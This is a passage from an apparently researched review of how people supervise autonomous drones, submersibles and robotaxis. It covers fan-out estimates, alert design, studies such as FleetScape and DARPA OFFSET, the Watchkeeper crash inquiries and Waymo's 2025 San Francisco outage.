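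Access does most good when people have a reason to use it. Participants whose training included occasional wrong diagnoses had such a reason, and they checked more. Alerts can also prompt checking, since a supervisor who knows that most alerts for rare faults are false will want to check the data behind them, but a green icon gives no reason to look further. Showing more of the automation's workings isn't a reliable substitute for a reason to check. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits for automation that controlled individual components, but their third experiment didn't reproduce them for automation that carried out whole procedures.

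#### Too busy to look

Supervisors with a heavy workload may not have time to open the data behind a summary. If software reports 60 sonar contacts an hour and each picture takes 40 seconds to open and judge, checking them all takes 40 minutes. A supervisor with only ten minutes to spare will see 15 pictures. Choosing those 15 at random would catch, on average, at most a quarter of the software's errors, so the value of having access to the pictures depends heavily on how well the display indicates which ones to open.

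Time pressure also changes how people use the data in front of them. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Mosier and others in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most noticeable cues instead of using all those available. On a summary display, the most noticeable cue is usually the software's conclusion, so a hurried supervisor may read the label, glance at the picture and count that as a check.

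#### Trusting one's own eyes too much

A supervisor can also check the data and wrongly overrule the software. In three experiments with nearly 275 students, published in 2002, Mary Dzindolet and others asked participants to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with the judgement of an automated aid available. Participants tended to rely on themselves, even when the aid would have served them better. The photographs resemble a drone's pictures, but the participants were not supervising a vehicle.

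Supervisors can easily underestimate how much accuracy they lose by overruling software that is more reliable than they are. Suppose the software correctly decides whether an object is a mine 90 per cent of the time, and a supervisor working from a blurred picture is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 34 of every 100 objects. The software will be right about 27 of these and the supervisor about 7. A supervisor who always prefers their own reading will feel careful but will lower the pair's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent.

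When a clear picture lets the supervisor judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, the supervisor and the vehicle disagree about 14 objects in 100, and the supervisor, rather than the vehicle, is now right about two-thirds of them. Supervisors therefore need to know how much a picture can show. On a compressed sonar image with 30 centimetres to the pixel, a cylinder 1.8 metres long is only six pixels long, which gives little basis for a confident opinion about its shape. The display could state the resolution next to the image and include an option to request a better image.

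A slow link makes this worse because it delivers small, coarse extracts. Draper and colleagues use the term "keyhole perspective" for the narrow view a remote operator gets when bandwidth is limited or sensor coverage is incomplete. They warn that it can lead to worse decisions.

#### Checking what the software left out

None of this helps with objects that the software never marked. To find those, the supervisor has to examine data that triggered no alert. One method is to show the supervisor a random sample of the stretches of seabed that the software declared clear, with its classification hidden. The supervisor then has to judge each stretch before seeing the label, which should discourage passive agreement and provides practice with ordinary pictures.

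The sample of "clear" stretches has to be fairly large. If 2 per cent of them contain a missed object and the supervisor recognises 80 per cent of such objects, a sample of 20 has about a 28 per cent chance of revealing at least one, and a sample of 60 has about a 62 per cent chance. At 40 seconds a picture, the larger sample takes 40 minutes to check. A crew could spread the work over a week of quiet periods, or give it to an analyst ashore after the vehicle returns with its full recordings.

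## Dividing attention among several vehicles

Every check on one vehicle takes time from the others. A supervisor who spends 40 seconds on one submersible's sonar picture isn't watching the other five. Whether that matters depends on how long those five can operate unattended. Researchers use this reasoning to estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

### The basic estimate

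The estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to a vehicle to bring it back to acceptable performance.

Suppose a survey drone repeatedly works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While it works alone, the supervisor can help 120 ÷ 20 = 6 other drones in turn. With the first drone, that makes seven:

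fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The formula comes from research on ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat its result as an ideal upper limit. Seven interactions of 20 seconds fill the whole 140-second cycle, so the supervisor could never pause or look around. The paper cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four of these drones would keep the supervisor busy 57 per cent of the time, and five would do so 71 per cent of the time.

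### Time spent waiting for the supervisor

Cummings and Mitchell add the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle waits within an interaction while the supervisor works out what is wrong and sends a solution. It waits in a queue while the supervisor deals with another vehicle, and it waits unnoticed if the supervisor doesn't realise that it needs help. Interaction time already includes the wait within an interaction, so the revised formula adds only queueing and unnoticed time:

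fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds in a queue and another 30 seconds because the operator has not noticed it, the estimate falls from seven to three (120 ÷ (20 + 40) + 1 = 3).

Designers can use the formula to compare improvements. Faster controls that halve the interaction time to 10 seconds raise the estimate to 3.4, which still allows only three whole drones. An alert that cuts the unnoticed time from 30 seconds to 5 raises the estimate to 4.4.

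The revised figure is also an upper limit. With three drones, the supervisor spends only 60 seconds of each 180-second cycle interacting with them, which leaves time for a fourth. But each drone already waits 40 seconds per cycle for help, and a fourth would lengthen the queue. The low estimate therefore has more to do with the time drones lose waiting than with a lack of supervisor time.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. The drones followed prepared plans, and participants changed the plans when unexpected events occurred. Three people used each of four schedule displays:

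- The "manual" display listed the schedule in a table.
- The "passive" display showed it as coloured timelines.
- The "active" display also highlighted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them.
- The "superactive" display used the timelines, and the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

The average wait was 82 seconds during an interaction, 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed waits made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 per cent with the superactive display and by up to 67 per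 cent with the other three.

The active display was supposed to relieve overload, but people using it fixated on the busy periods it predicted. They spent so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the mission.

With only three people per display, the differences between displays are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a drone's problem as unnoticed for as long as the participant was inactive, so their measure could include time when the participant had seen the problem and was thinking about it.

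### What the formula leaves out

Both versions assume identical vehicles that need help at unrelated times. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume independent tasks in their work on robot teams, and note that mixed teams raise additional issues. If jamming disrupts all seven drones in the example at once, the last one waits 120 seconds for its turn and, at 20 metres per second, flies 2.4 kilometres in that time. An average waiting time measured on days without jamming wouldn't reveal this danger.

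The fan-out formula also gives every second of waiting the same weight. One drone may need a minute of help choosing photographs while another is 45 seconds from hitting a hillside. If the supervisor helps the first drone first, the second will crash, but the fan-out estimate is the same in either order.

Coordination among vehicles can raise or lower the number that one person can supervise. One order can direct ten drones flying as a group, but a fault in one drone that relays messages can cut off all the others. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that people have to command vehicles in groups to manage large numbers of them, but that this leaves them less able to observe and direct individual vehicles.

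Perkins also criticises neglect time because it mixes how long a robot can work alone with how long a person chooses to leave it. If a cautious supervisor returns after 60 seconds to a drone that could have worked for 120, the basic formula gives four drones instead of seven, although the drones are no less capable. Perkins's model separates the two quantities, and in three experiments it predicted fan-out more accurately than the older formulas, which tend to overestimate it.

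Finally, a supervisor who switches vehicles needs time to remember what the next one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of the interaction, but they couldn't measure it from their records of mouse and cursor activity. An interaction time measured with a single vehicle omits it, because the person never switches. If remembering takes 10 seconds on top of the 20 seconds of help, the basic estimate falls from seven drones to five.

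### Returning to a vehicle after an absence

A display could shorten that time by showing what changed while the supervisor was busy elsewhere, as Massie and colleagues proposed for people returning from an interruption. It could list the changes, mark them on the map or replay them at high speed. A replay of ten minutes at 20 times normal speed takes 30 seconds, during which the supervisor neglects the other vehicles again. Reading a list takes less time but doesn't show where things happened.

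The software has to record events as well as compare the vehicle's condition before and after. If a submersible loses its position fix for six minutes and then regains it, its condition looks the same at both times, but the survey it made during those six minutes may be in the wrong place.

Each vehicle also needs its own starting point, because the supervisor may have looked at one a minute ago and another 15 minutes ago. The software can log when the supervisor last opened each vehicle's page, but they may not have read it. Eye tracking might be a better guide. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) describes an experiment in which Ratwani and others used people's gaze to predict when they were losing awareness and would make an error.

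Sibley and colleagues warned that frequent switching could weaken awareness, and wrote that researchers still needed to learn what information operators require when they hand vehicles over to each other. Neither Cummings and Mitchell nor the newer experiments on fleet size compared supervisors with and without a summary of changes, so these studies can't show how much such a summary helps. A direct test would interrupt both groups in the same way, then compare how soon they acted correctly and which events they missed.

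### How awareness and workload change with numbers

Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, measured how quickly pilots could find their drones on a map. In a simulator, five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to drones, whose number grew from one to seven. The pilots occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long their gaze took to reach it.

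| Drones | Median time to find the drone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 seconds |
| 3 | 0.80 seconds |
| 4 | 0.54 seconds |
| 6 | 0.75 seconds |
| 7 | 0.67 seconds |

Shillig and colleagues had only weak evidence for their conclusion that awareness appeared to decline with more than two drones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots found a drone almost as quickly among four as among two. The number of drones also rose during the session, so the pilots were more practised by the time they reached seven.

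The mistakes are more informative than the times. Pilots sometimes looked at the wrong drone first, often one they had just been dealing with. On a map this delays them by a fraction of a second, but a supervisor who confuses two drones when giving an order could send the wrong one into danger.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on what happens when the number of drones changes. A total of 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and they reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

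Removing two drones tended to leave workload the same as or higher than if people had watched the smaller number all along. Adding two tended to leave it the same as or lower than if they had watched the larger number all along. This pattern disappeared with changes of eight or more. Small changes barely affected accuracy, but it fell when eight drones were added and rose when eight were removed.

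Hunt and colleagues interpret the first result as workload left over from the busier clip. But people may also have started from their previous rating and adjusted it too little, which would produce the same pattern after both increases and decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest using large changes to "shock" supervisors out of the leftover workload, which seems premature when the evidence comes from such short clips. It is still sensible not to assume that a supervisor recovers as soon as they have two fewer drones to supervise.

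#### FleetScape

A more realistic experiment used professional and other experienced drone pilots. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality interface, in which a headset adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the room. The main object is a three-dimensional miniature of the site with models of the drones, their routes and the parts of each building they have finished, accompanied by a flat map and a status board. The pilot can fly one drone by hand while the others continue automatically.

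Six pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers measured awareness with the freeze method, pausing each seven-minute mission three times.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
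| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots kept a fairly good picture of the mission but knew less about individual drones, with most of the decline between 5 and 10 drones. With 5, they rerouted drones to finish the buildings efficiently, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One pilot described 5 as comfortable and 10 as "pushing it", and would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

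Some of the decline may come from how the researchers measured it. Pilots had to say how many drones had stopped and why, which is harder to answer fully when more have stopped. Output per drone may also have fallen because some drones were running out of work nearby, as the 15 drones covered about 480 of the site's 532 inspection points.

Before the main experiment, Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out of 10.6 from trial sessions. On average, a drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds, and 263 ÷ 24.8 = 10.6. They call this an upper limit because delays and poor video would lengthen real interventions, and they consider 5 to 10 drones more practical. Even 10 may be too many if the supervisor's main duty is to notice drones in trouble, given how much awareness of the drones' condition had already fallen.

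### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise many more vehicles comes from OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that tested swarms at military training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" Their team's "swarm commander" directed small drones and ground robots, some of them simulated, to gather intelligence and then find and secure a target.

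The commander couldn't see the town directly. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of it, with coloured groups of vehicles and symbols for the hazards they had found. Pointing at a vehicle showed its type, equipment, battery level, current task and planned route, and whether its data were up to date. Other panels counted the available vehicles and listed current tasks and threats. Sounds announced important events, and a synthetic voice reported failed tasks.

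The team prepared mission plans in advance, and the commander started each phase when conditions were right. The commander could also order a task, such as surveying a building, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. Drones with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. If each of 100 vehicles had needed 20 seconds of individual help, then by the basic formula each would have had to work alone for 33 minutes. Group orders and automatic replacements removed much of the need for this individual help.

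#### Estimating the commander's workload

At the final exercise, in November 2021, two commanders wore sensors while working in shifts. Software used measurements such as heart-rate variability, posture and surrounding noise to estimate mental, auditory and physical workload every five seconds. It also detected speech. The visual workload estimate came from a model of a similar job. The software combined these components into one score and classified scores of 60 or more as overload.

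Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level. Each estimate covered five seconds, so these add up to about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. According to Oregon State University (2024), where Adams works, the commanders crossed the threshold often but for only a few minutes at a time. They also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

The 3.2 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers had trained the software on a different task, a laboratory simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. They also didn't measure visual workload, although the commander's job was largely visual. If the model underestimated visual workload, the software would have missed some periods of overload.

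Both commanders had helped develop the system and used the interface for several hours a week, so the result shows what experts can do. The search was also easier than in a real town, because enemies, civilians and clues were represented by printed markers that the software could read reliably. The commander didn't have to decide whether a blurred figure was a civilian, which could take a minute or more each time.

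*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work differently, among five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives but didn't command the swarm directly, and the operator turned the plan into orders. Adams and colleagues' team also relied on people in the field to change batteries during missions. In these exercises, "one person" therefore means that one person gave the swarm orders while others kept it working.

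### Delivery drones and wildfire crews

Civil researchers reached a similar figure for a very different job, but with computer models instead of people. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study by the university alliance ASSURE for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), modelled one supervisor with up to 100 delivery drones and another with up to 11 drones that start controlled fires along a ridge and watch the results. The delivery drones fly independently, while the wildfire drones have to work together in difficult terrain. The wildfire supervisor has nearly twice as many different tasks.

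The models simulated the supervisor's workload over thousands of shifts and missions. Shift length and breaks made no significant difference to the delivery supervisor's workload. The number of drones had one of the largest effects, though most effects were small. For the wildfire drones, team size was the main influence. These findings partly reflect an assumption built into the models that workload rises with the time needed to scan the drones.

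ASSURE compared ways of dealing with exceptions, events that software can't handle alone. When a delivery drone lost its control link or collided with another, workload rose only slightly if the supervisor immediately passed the problem to a specialist colleague, and rose more if the supervisor had to deal with it while watching the other drones. An emergency in the airspace reduced workload because the supervisor had fewer drones to watch after landing them or handing them over, not because the operation was going well.

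The delivery model covers only the flights to and from the customer, not take-off, landing or the delivery itself. ASSURE had planned trials with people but dropped them to expand the modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. Its review of about 100 earlier papers found no field studies that resembled the planned civil operations, and few that measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft. An applicant who wants the FAA to waive its limit of one small drone per pilot therefore can't rely on the figure of 100 as evidence that people can do the job safely.

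### Why the ratio depends on the job

Small changes in the rate of exceptions can change the number of vehicles one person can supervise more than a better display might. The FleetScape estimate assumes that each drone has 0.4 GPS errors per seven-minute mission. If there were no GPS errors and everything else stayed the same, the estimated fan-out would rise from 10.6 to about 17. With three times as many errors, it would fall to about six.

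The length of each exception is just as important. If a delivery drone needs five minutes of help once every ten hours, it takes up half a minute of the supervisor's time per hour. If a wildfire drone needs a one-minute decision every 15 minutes, it takes up four minutes per hour. Eleven wildfire drones would occupy the supervisor for 44 minutes of each hour, as much as 88 delivery drones would.

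The same aircraft can need very different amounts of attention depending on the mission. Sibley and colleagues contrast a mapping flight, which needs little or no human input once airborne, with direct support for troops in combat, which needs a great deal. Military planners often assign the same crew to both, mainly in case of an emergency. Many laboratory studies give participants six or seven tasks a minute, so they don't show how well a supervisor would respond after an uneventful hour.

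An organisation could plan for the average workload and bring in extra people for exceptions, as in ASSURE's model. The ratio of vehicles to people should then include them. If two supervisors watch 100 delivery drones each and share one specialist, three people oversee 200 drones, or about 67 each. If a storm affects both fleets at once, requests to the specialist may also queue.

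## Stepping in with an incomplete picture

To rescue a vehicle in trouble, a supervisor has to notice the problem, find the vehicle, understand its state and intention, judge whether acting is better than waiting, act, and confirm that the action worked. Each step needs its own information:

| Step | Minimum information | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sign that the vehicle has left its plan or soon will | The supervisor keeps working on another vehicle |
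| Find | Which vehicle it is, where it is and how old that position is | The supervisor sends the order to the wrong vehicle |
| Understand | The vehicle's mode, its next move and the reason for it | The supervisor mistakes an automatic recovery for a fault, or the reverse |
| Judge | What will happen if nobody acts, how soon, and what each command would do now | The supervisor interrupts a recovery that was working, or waits too long |
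| Act | Whether this station may give the order and whether the vehicle can receive it | The supervisor loses time on an order that can't work |
| Confirm | Receipt of the order and a measured change in what the vehicle is doing | The supervisor turns away too soon, or repeats an order that worked |

Suppose one person supervises four survey boats in an estuary, and one turns left off its survey line. It may be avoiding a kayak, going home with a low battery, or turning because its rudder has jammed. All three look the same on a map. If the boat's label reads "avoiding kayak, back on line in 40 seconds", the supervisor can leave it alone. If the boat is still turning after two minutes, the label is probably wrong, and the supervisor needs the radar picture and the rudder angle.

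A control's position can mislead a supervisor about the vehicle's state. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential aviation safety reports, describes a drone flown by two remote pilots with separate controllers. An arm/disarm setting had most likely become mismatched between the controllers, and the drone took off with it still on "disarm". The pilots' checklist didn't require them to check the setting with each other. A switch shows what somebody selected, so a display should also show the setting that the vehicle reports.

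When the link is slow, a supervisor has to wait to see whether an order has worked. If orders and reports each take 5 seconds to travel and the boat takes 4 seconds to respond, the supervisor will see no change for 14 seconds. A supervisor who orders "turn 20 degrees right", sees nothing after 8 seconds and repeats the order will turn the boat 40 degrees. Repeating an order to steer a particular heading would do no harm.

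A supervisor's command may not take effect. In July 2019, a remote pilot lost control of a prototype Alauda Airspeeder at a demonstration in southern England and activated a "kill switch" that should have ended the flight immediately. The switch had no effect, according to *Accredited Representative to UK AAIB into the loss of control*, a notice from Australia's transport safety bureau. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entered airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick, and fell to the ground when its battery ran out. If a display had shown "flight terminated" as soon as the pilot used the switch, it would have been dangerously wrong.

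### When an order would arrive too late

Some emergencies are over before an order can reach the vehicle. While the supervisor is finding out, deciding and responding, the vehicle covers this distance:

distance = speed × (report delay + decision time + order delay + response time)

Suppose a submersible travelling at 2 metres per second detects a wreck 100 metres ahead. Its report takes 20 seconds to arrive, the supervisor takes 30 seconds to decide, the order takes 20 seconds to get back and the submersible takes 5 seconds to turn. That adds up to 75 seconds, but the submersible hits the wreck after 50. The supervisor would have to decide within 5 seconds to prevent the collision.

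A submersible near a wreck needs a limit that the crew sets before launch, such as turning away from any object within 40 metres. A better picture of the wreck wouldn't help. The supervisor has to know the limit, what triggers it and what the submersible will do next. Most of that information belongs in the planning display. During the mission, a short message that the limit has taken effect may be enough.

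A limit works only if the vehicle measures the right thing correctly. A boundary that depends on satellite navigation won't stop a vehicle whose position reading is false. The automatic response can also be wrong for the situation, as in a US Air Force accident that CHIRP describes. The pilot's workstation locked up and the pilot could no longer control the aircraft, which followed its pre-programmed logic and headed back to base. The Air Force found that this contributed significantly to the accident, as did the selection of a go-around or missed approach route.

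The finding on the lock-up also includes a lack of documented procedures for making many detailed status requests in a short time. A pilot trying to understand a problem has good reason to make such requests, but may lose the ability to act if the requests freeze the workstation. Designers should therefore separate control commands from data requests, so that a stalled request can't block an urgent command.

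### Alerts by sight, sound and touch

Alerts mainly help a supervisor notice a problem and find the vehicle. Supervisors are usually watching a screen, and the psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that tasks interfere with each other less when they use different senses. This adds to Grindley and colleagues' case for alerts by sound or touch.

Much of the evidence comes from drivers taking over from automated cars. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Vibrating seats shortened drivers' reaction times but made steering somewhat less stable. Drivers responded faster to a vibration in one place than to one that swept across the seat. Of seven combinations of visual, sound and touch signals, using all three produced the best takeovers. A meta-analysis found that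 adding touch improved performance most under high workload. Another found that touch worked better than visual signals for takeover requests when drivers were doing visually demanding tasks.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment is closer to supervising unmanned vehicles. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University watched a simulated car or drone that moved by itself until up to three other vehicles converged on it. They had four camera views on screens, a vest with 40 vibrating points, or both. A vibration on the back showed the direction of each hazard. For the drone, another on the chest or abdomen showed whether the hazard was above or below. In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations had worked for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the vest used single points.

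After each trial, participants rated their own awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, and their workload.

| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground vehicle | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The paper's text gives 23.7 instead of 25.5 for the ground vehicle with screens and vest, but the separate ratings behind the score add up to about 25.4.

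Compared with screens alone, people rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens. They rated their understanding of the situation significantly higher only when they had both. The drone was harder to monitor with every display, perhaps because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of 8 at one height. Workload didn't differ significantly between displays, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest increase.

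These ratings are weak evidence that the vest made anyone more aware. People gave higher ratings with the vest on and the screens off, when they could see nothing, than with the screens alone. The vest signalled every hazard, so participants had no reason to suspect they were missing one. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which scores from this technique were more closely related to people's confidence, while the freeze method measured how accurate their knowledge was.

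Participants didn't have to intervene, but they reported aloud how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order. Scoring those reports would have given a more objective measure, but the analysis compares only the ratings. A sound also announced the hazards in every condition, so the experiment didn't test whether touch helps people notice them.

A vibrating vest may be harder to use with several vehicles. If six drones are flying in different directions, a vibration on the left could mean danger to the left of any of them. If the supervisor also heard the vehicle's name, they would know where to look, and the screen could then show the reason for the alert. Wang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

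### The Watchkeeper crashes

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that can take off and land automatically. Its ground crew includes a handling pilot and a payload operator. Crashes wrecked at least five of the Army's 54 Watchkeepers between 2014 and 2018, and in several of those crashes, what the crew believed the aircraft was doing didn't match what the software had registered.

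#### WK050: an engine cut during a go-around

On 13 June 2018, WK050 landed beyond its planned touchdown point at West Wales Airport and veered to the right. Its computer failed to register the landing. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the aircraft was at a height of 40 feet (12 metres). It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

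BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes a Ministry of Defence report that concluded that cutting the engine caused the accident. The report also found that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its automatic go-around and could have tried to land again.

The quoted findings show what the aircraft and the pilot did, but not what the crew saw or why the pilot acted. The crew may have had no clear message that the aircraft was going around. They may have had the message but not understood that the aircraft could complete the manoeuvre safely. Or the pilot may have decided to stop the engine while the aircraft was running off the runway, but pressed the control after it had left the ground. At an assumed climb rate of 3 metres per second, the aircraft would have reached 12 metres in four seconds.

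Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A prominent "going around automatically" message would help with the first, and training on what the aircraft does after an abort would help with the second. The third is harder to prevent because cutting the engine is a sensible way to stop an aircraft on the ground. The engine cutoff could require confirmation once the aircraft is airborne, but that would also delay a pilot who needed to stop a drone heading for people.

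The software's earlier error may also have made the decision harder. It had failed to detect the landing, so its estimate of the aircraft's state was wrong on the runway and became correct once the aircraft took off again. A crew that had just seen this error would have had some reason to distrust the abort that followed.

#### WK031 and WK006: a false landing and an override

WK031 had the opposite problem in 2014. According to FlightGlobal's report on the official inquiry, the aircraft was approaching the runway in turbulent air when its computer wrongly registered a touchdown. The software pitched the nose down, as it would to slow the aircraft after landing, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The landing system indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed, and they didn't know about the accident until they heard a "crash" call on the control tower's radio frequency. They then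 tried to cut the engine, without effect.

This is a clear case of a summary display showing false information. Height data from a sensor that played no part in the landing decision might have revealed the error, but probably not in time to save the aircraft, because an object falling freely from 10 metres hits the ground in about 1.4 seconds. With better information, the crew would have known about the crash sooner, but a better check in the software before it lowered the nose might have prevented it.

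In November 2015, the Army drone WK006 twice failed to land safely at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. The crew then selected a "master override", and the aircraft hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). A crew deciding whether to use such a function needs to know what it lets the aircraft do and which protections it switches off, neither of which is clear from the label "override".

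#### Sensors, training and worn wires

A better display might not have removed the causes of other crashes. WK042 crashed in February 2017 during bad-weather trials. Cambrian News reported that the inquiry concluded moisture in an airspeed sensor had caused the automatic flight system to malfunction and stall the aircraft. A crew might have spotted a false airspeed by comparing it with other readings, but the first fault was in the sensor.

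WK043 crashed into Cardigan Bay seven weeks later, about 20 minutes into a training flight. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* says investigators blamed a computer failure and found that inadequate training contributed. The two inquiries led the safety authority's former head to criticise the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence. Janes quotes him as saying that they had given Watchkeeper crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". Training and display design are hard to separate in such a case, because a more complicated display requires more training.

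A crew can also do everything expected and still lose the aircraft. In a US Air Force report, investigators traced the August 2025 crash of an MQ-9A Reaper to chafed wiring in the unit that controlled the fuel supply, a fault that more data on the screen would not have fixed. When the engine ran out of fuel, the crew followed their forced-landing checklist and chose a relatively isolated patch of ground.

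### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

Waymo's driverless taxis use a narrower form of human intervention. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the cars' software in particular situations. According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, the car sends live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect, then waits for the agent's answer before continuing. The software has already detected the problem and identified the car, so the agent mainly has to understand the scene and judge what the car should do.

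On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes request a person's confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park.

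At a hearing described by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials heard that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. As a result, people next to a stopped car, who could see what was wrong, had trouble reaching anyone who could help.

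A queue can form quickly even if each request is easy to answer. If 20 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes for an agent. Showing agents a clearer video wouldn't shorten the queue much if they spent most of the 30 seconds opening the request and replying.

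Knowing that the district had lost power could have resolved many of the requests at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks. Whether it is an improvement depends on how often agents had been correcting the cars, and Waymo's account gives no figure for that.

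Agents who deal with one car at a time may also miss problems that involve several. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and that particular cars might have to be moved first. An agent with a clear view from one car might not know that the car behind has to reverse before this one can move. For this, a simple map of all the stopped cars would be more useful than any single camera.

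The agents may not have been the only bottleneck. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and live video is hard to send over a weak connection. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog but doesn't say how many requests there were, how long they waited or whether lost connections contributed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. If he is right, the company needed a plan for many cars requesting help at once.

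### What accident reports can show about displays

Investigators can often reconstruct what an aircraft did and which commands its crew gave. They may also work out what the aircraft would have done without the crew, as with WK050, or establish that a system gave false information, as with WK031. These findings can show that a display was wrong, but it is much harder to show that a different one would have prevented the crash, because investigators would have to know what the crew would have noticed, understood and done with it.

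Investigators' findings depend partly on what they look for. The terms of reference in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) required the panel to examine the equipment, training, planning and orders, along with any contributory factors. They didn't specifically cover what the crew's screens had shown. The panel could have treated a confusing screen as a contributory factor, but might have examined it less closely than the training records, which the terms named.

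Some evidence is lost or withheld. Investigators never recovered the wreckage of a Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean in December 2024, so the root cause remained unclear. Task & Purpose reports that they found no error by the crew, however. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed some material from the WK050 report before releasing it, to protect personal data, international relations and its suppliers' commercial interests. The material removed for commercial reasons covered technical details of a contractor's system, which an outsider might need to judge the design of the controls.

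Investigations of smaller incidents may rely mainly on the operator's account. In March 2023 the remote pilot of a Prion Mk3 drone saw that its engine had stopped. CHIRP's *The Swiss cheese strikes again* explains that the aircraft had in fact lost all electrical power. *UAS Prion Mk3* (2024), the report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), lists a form submitted by the operator as its source of information. The operator knows the aircraft well but may not recognise a weakness in a display it uses every day.

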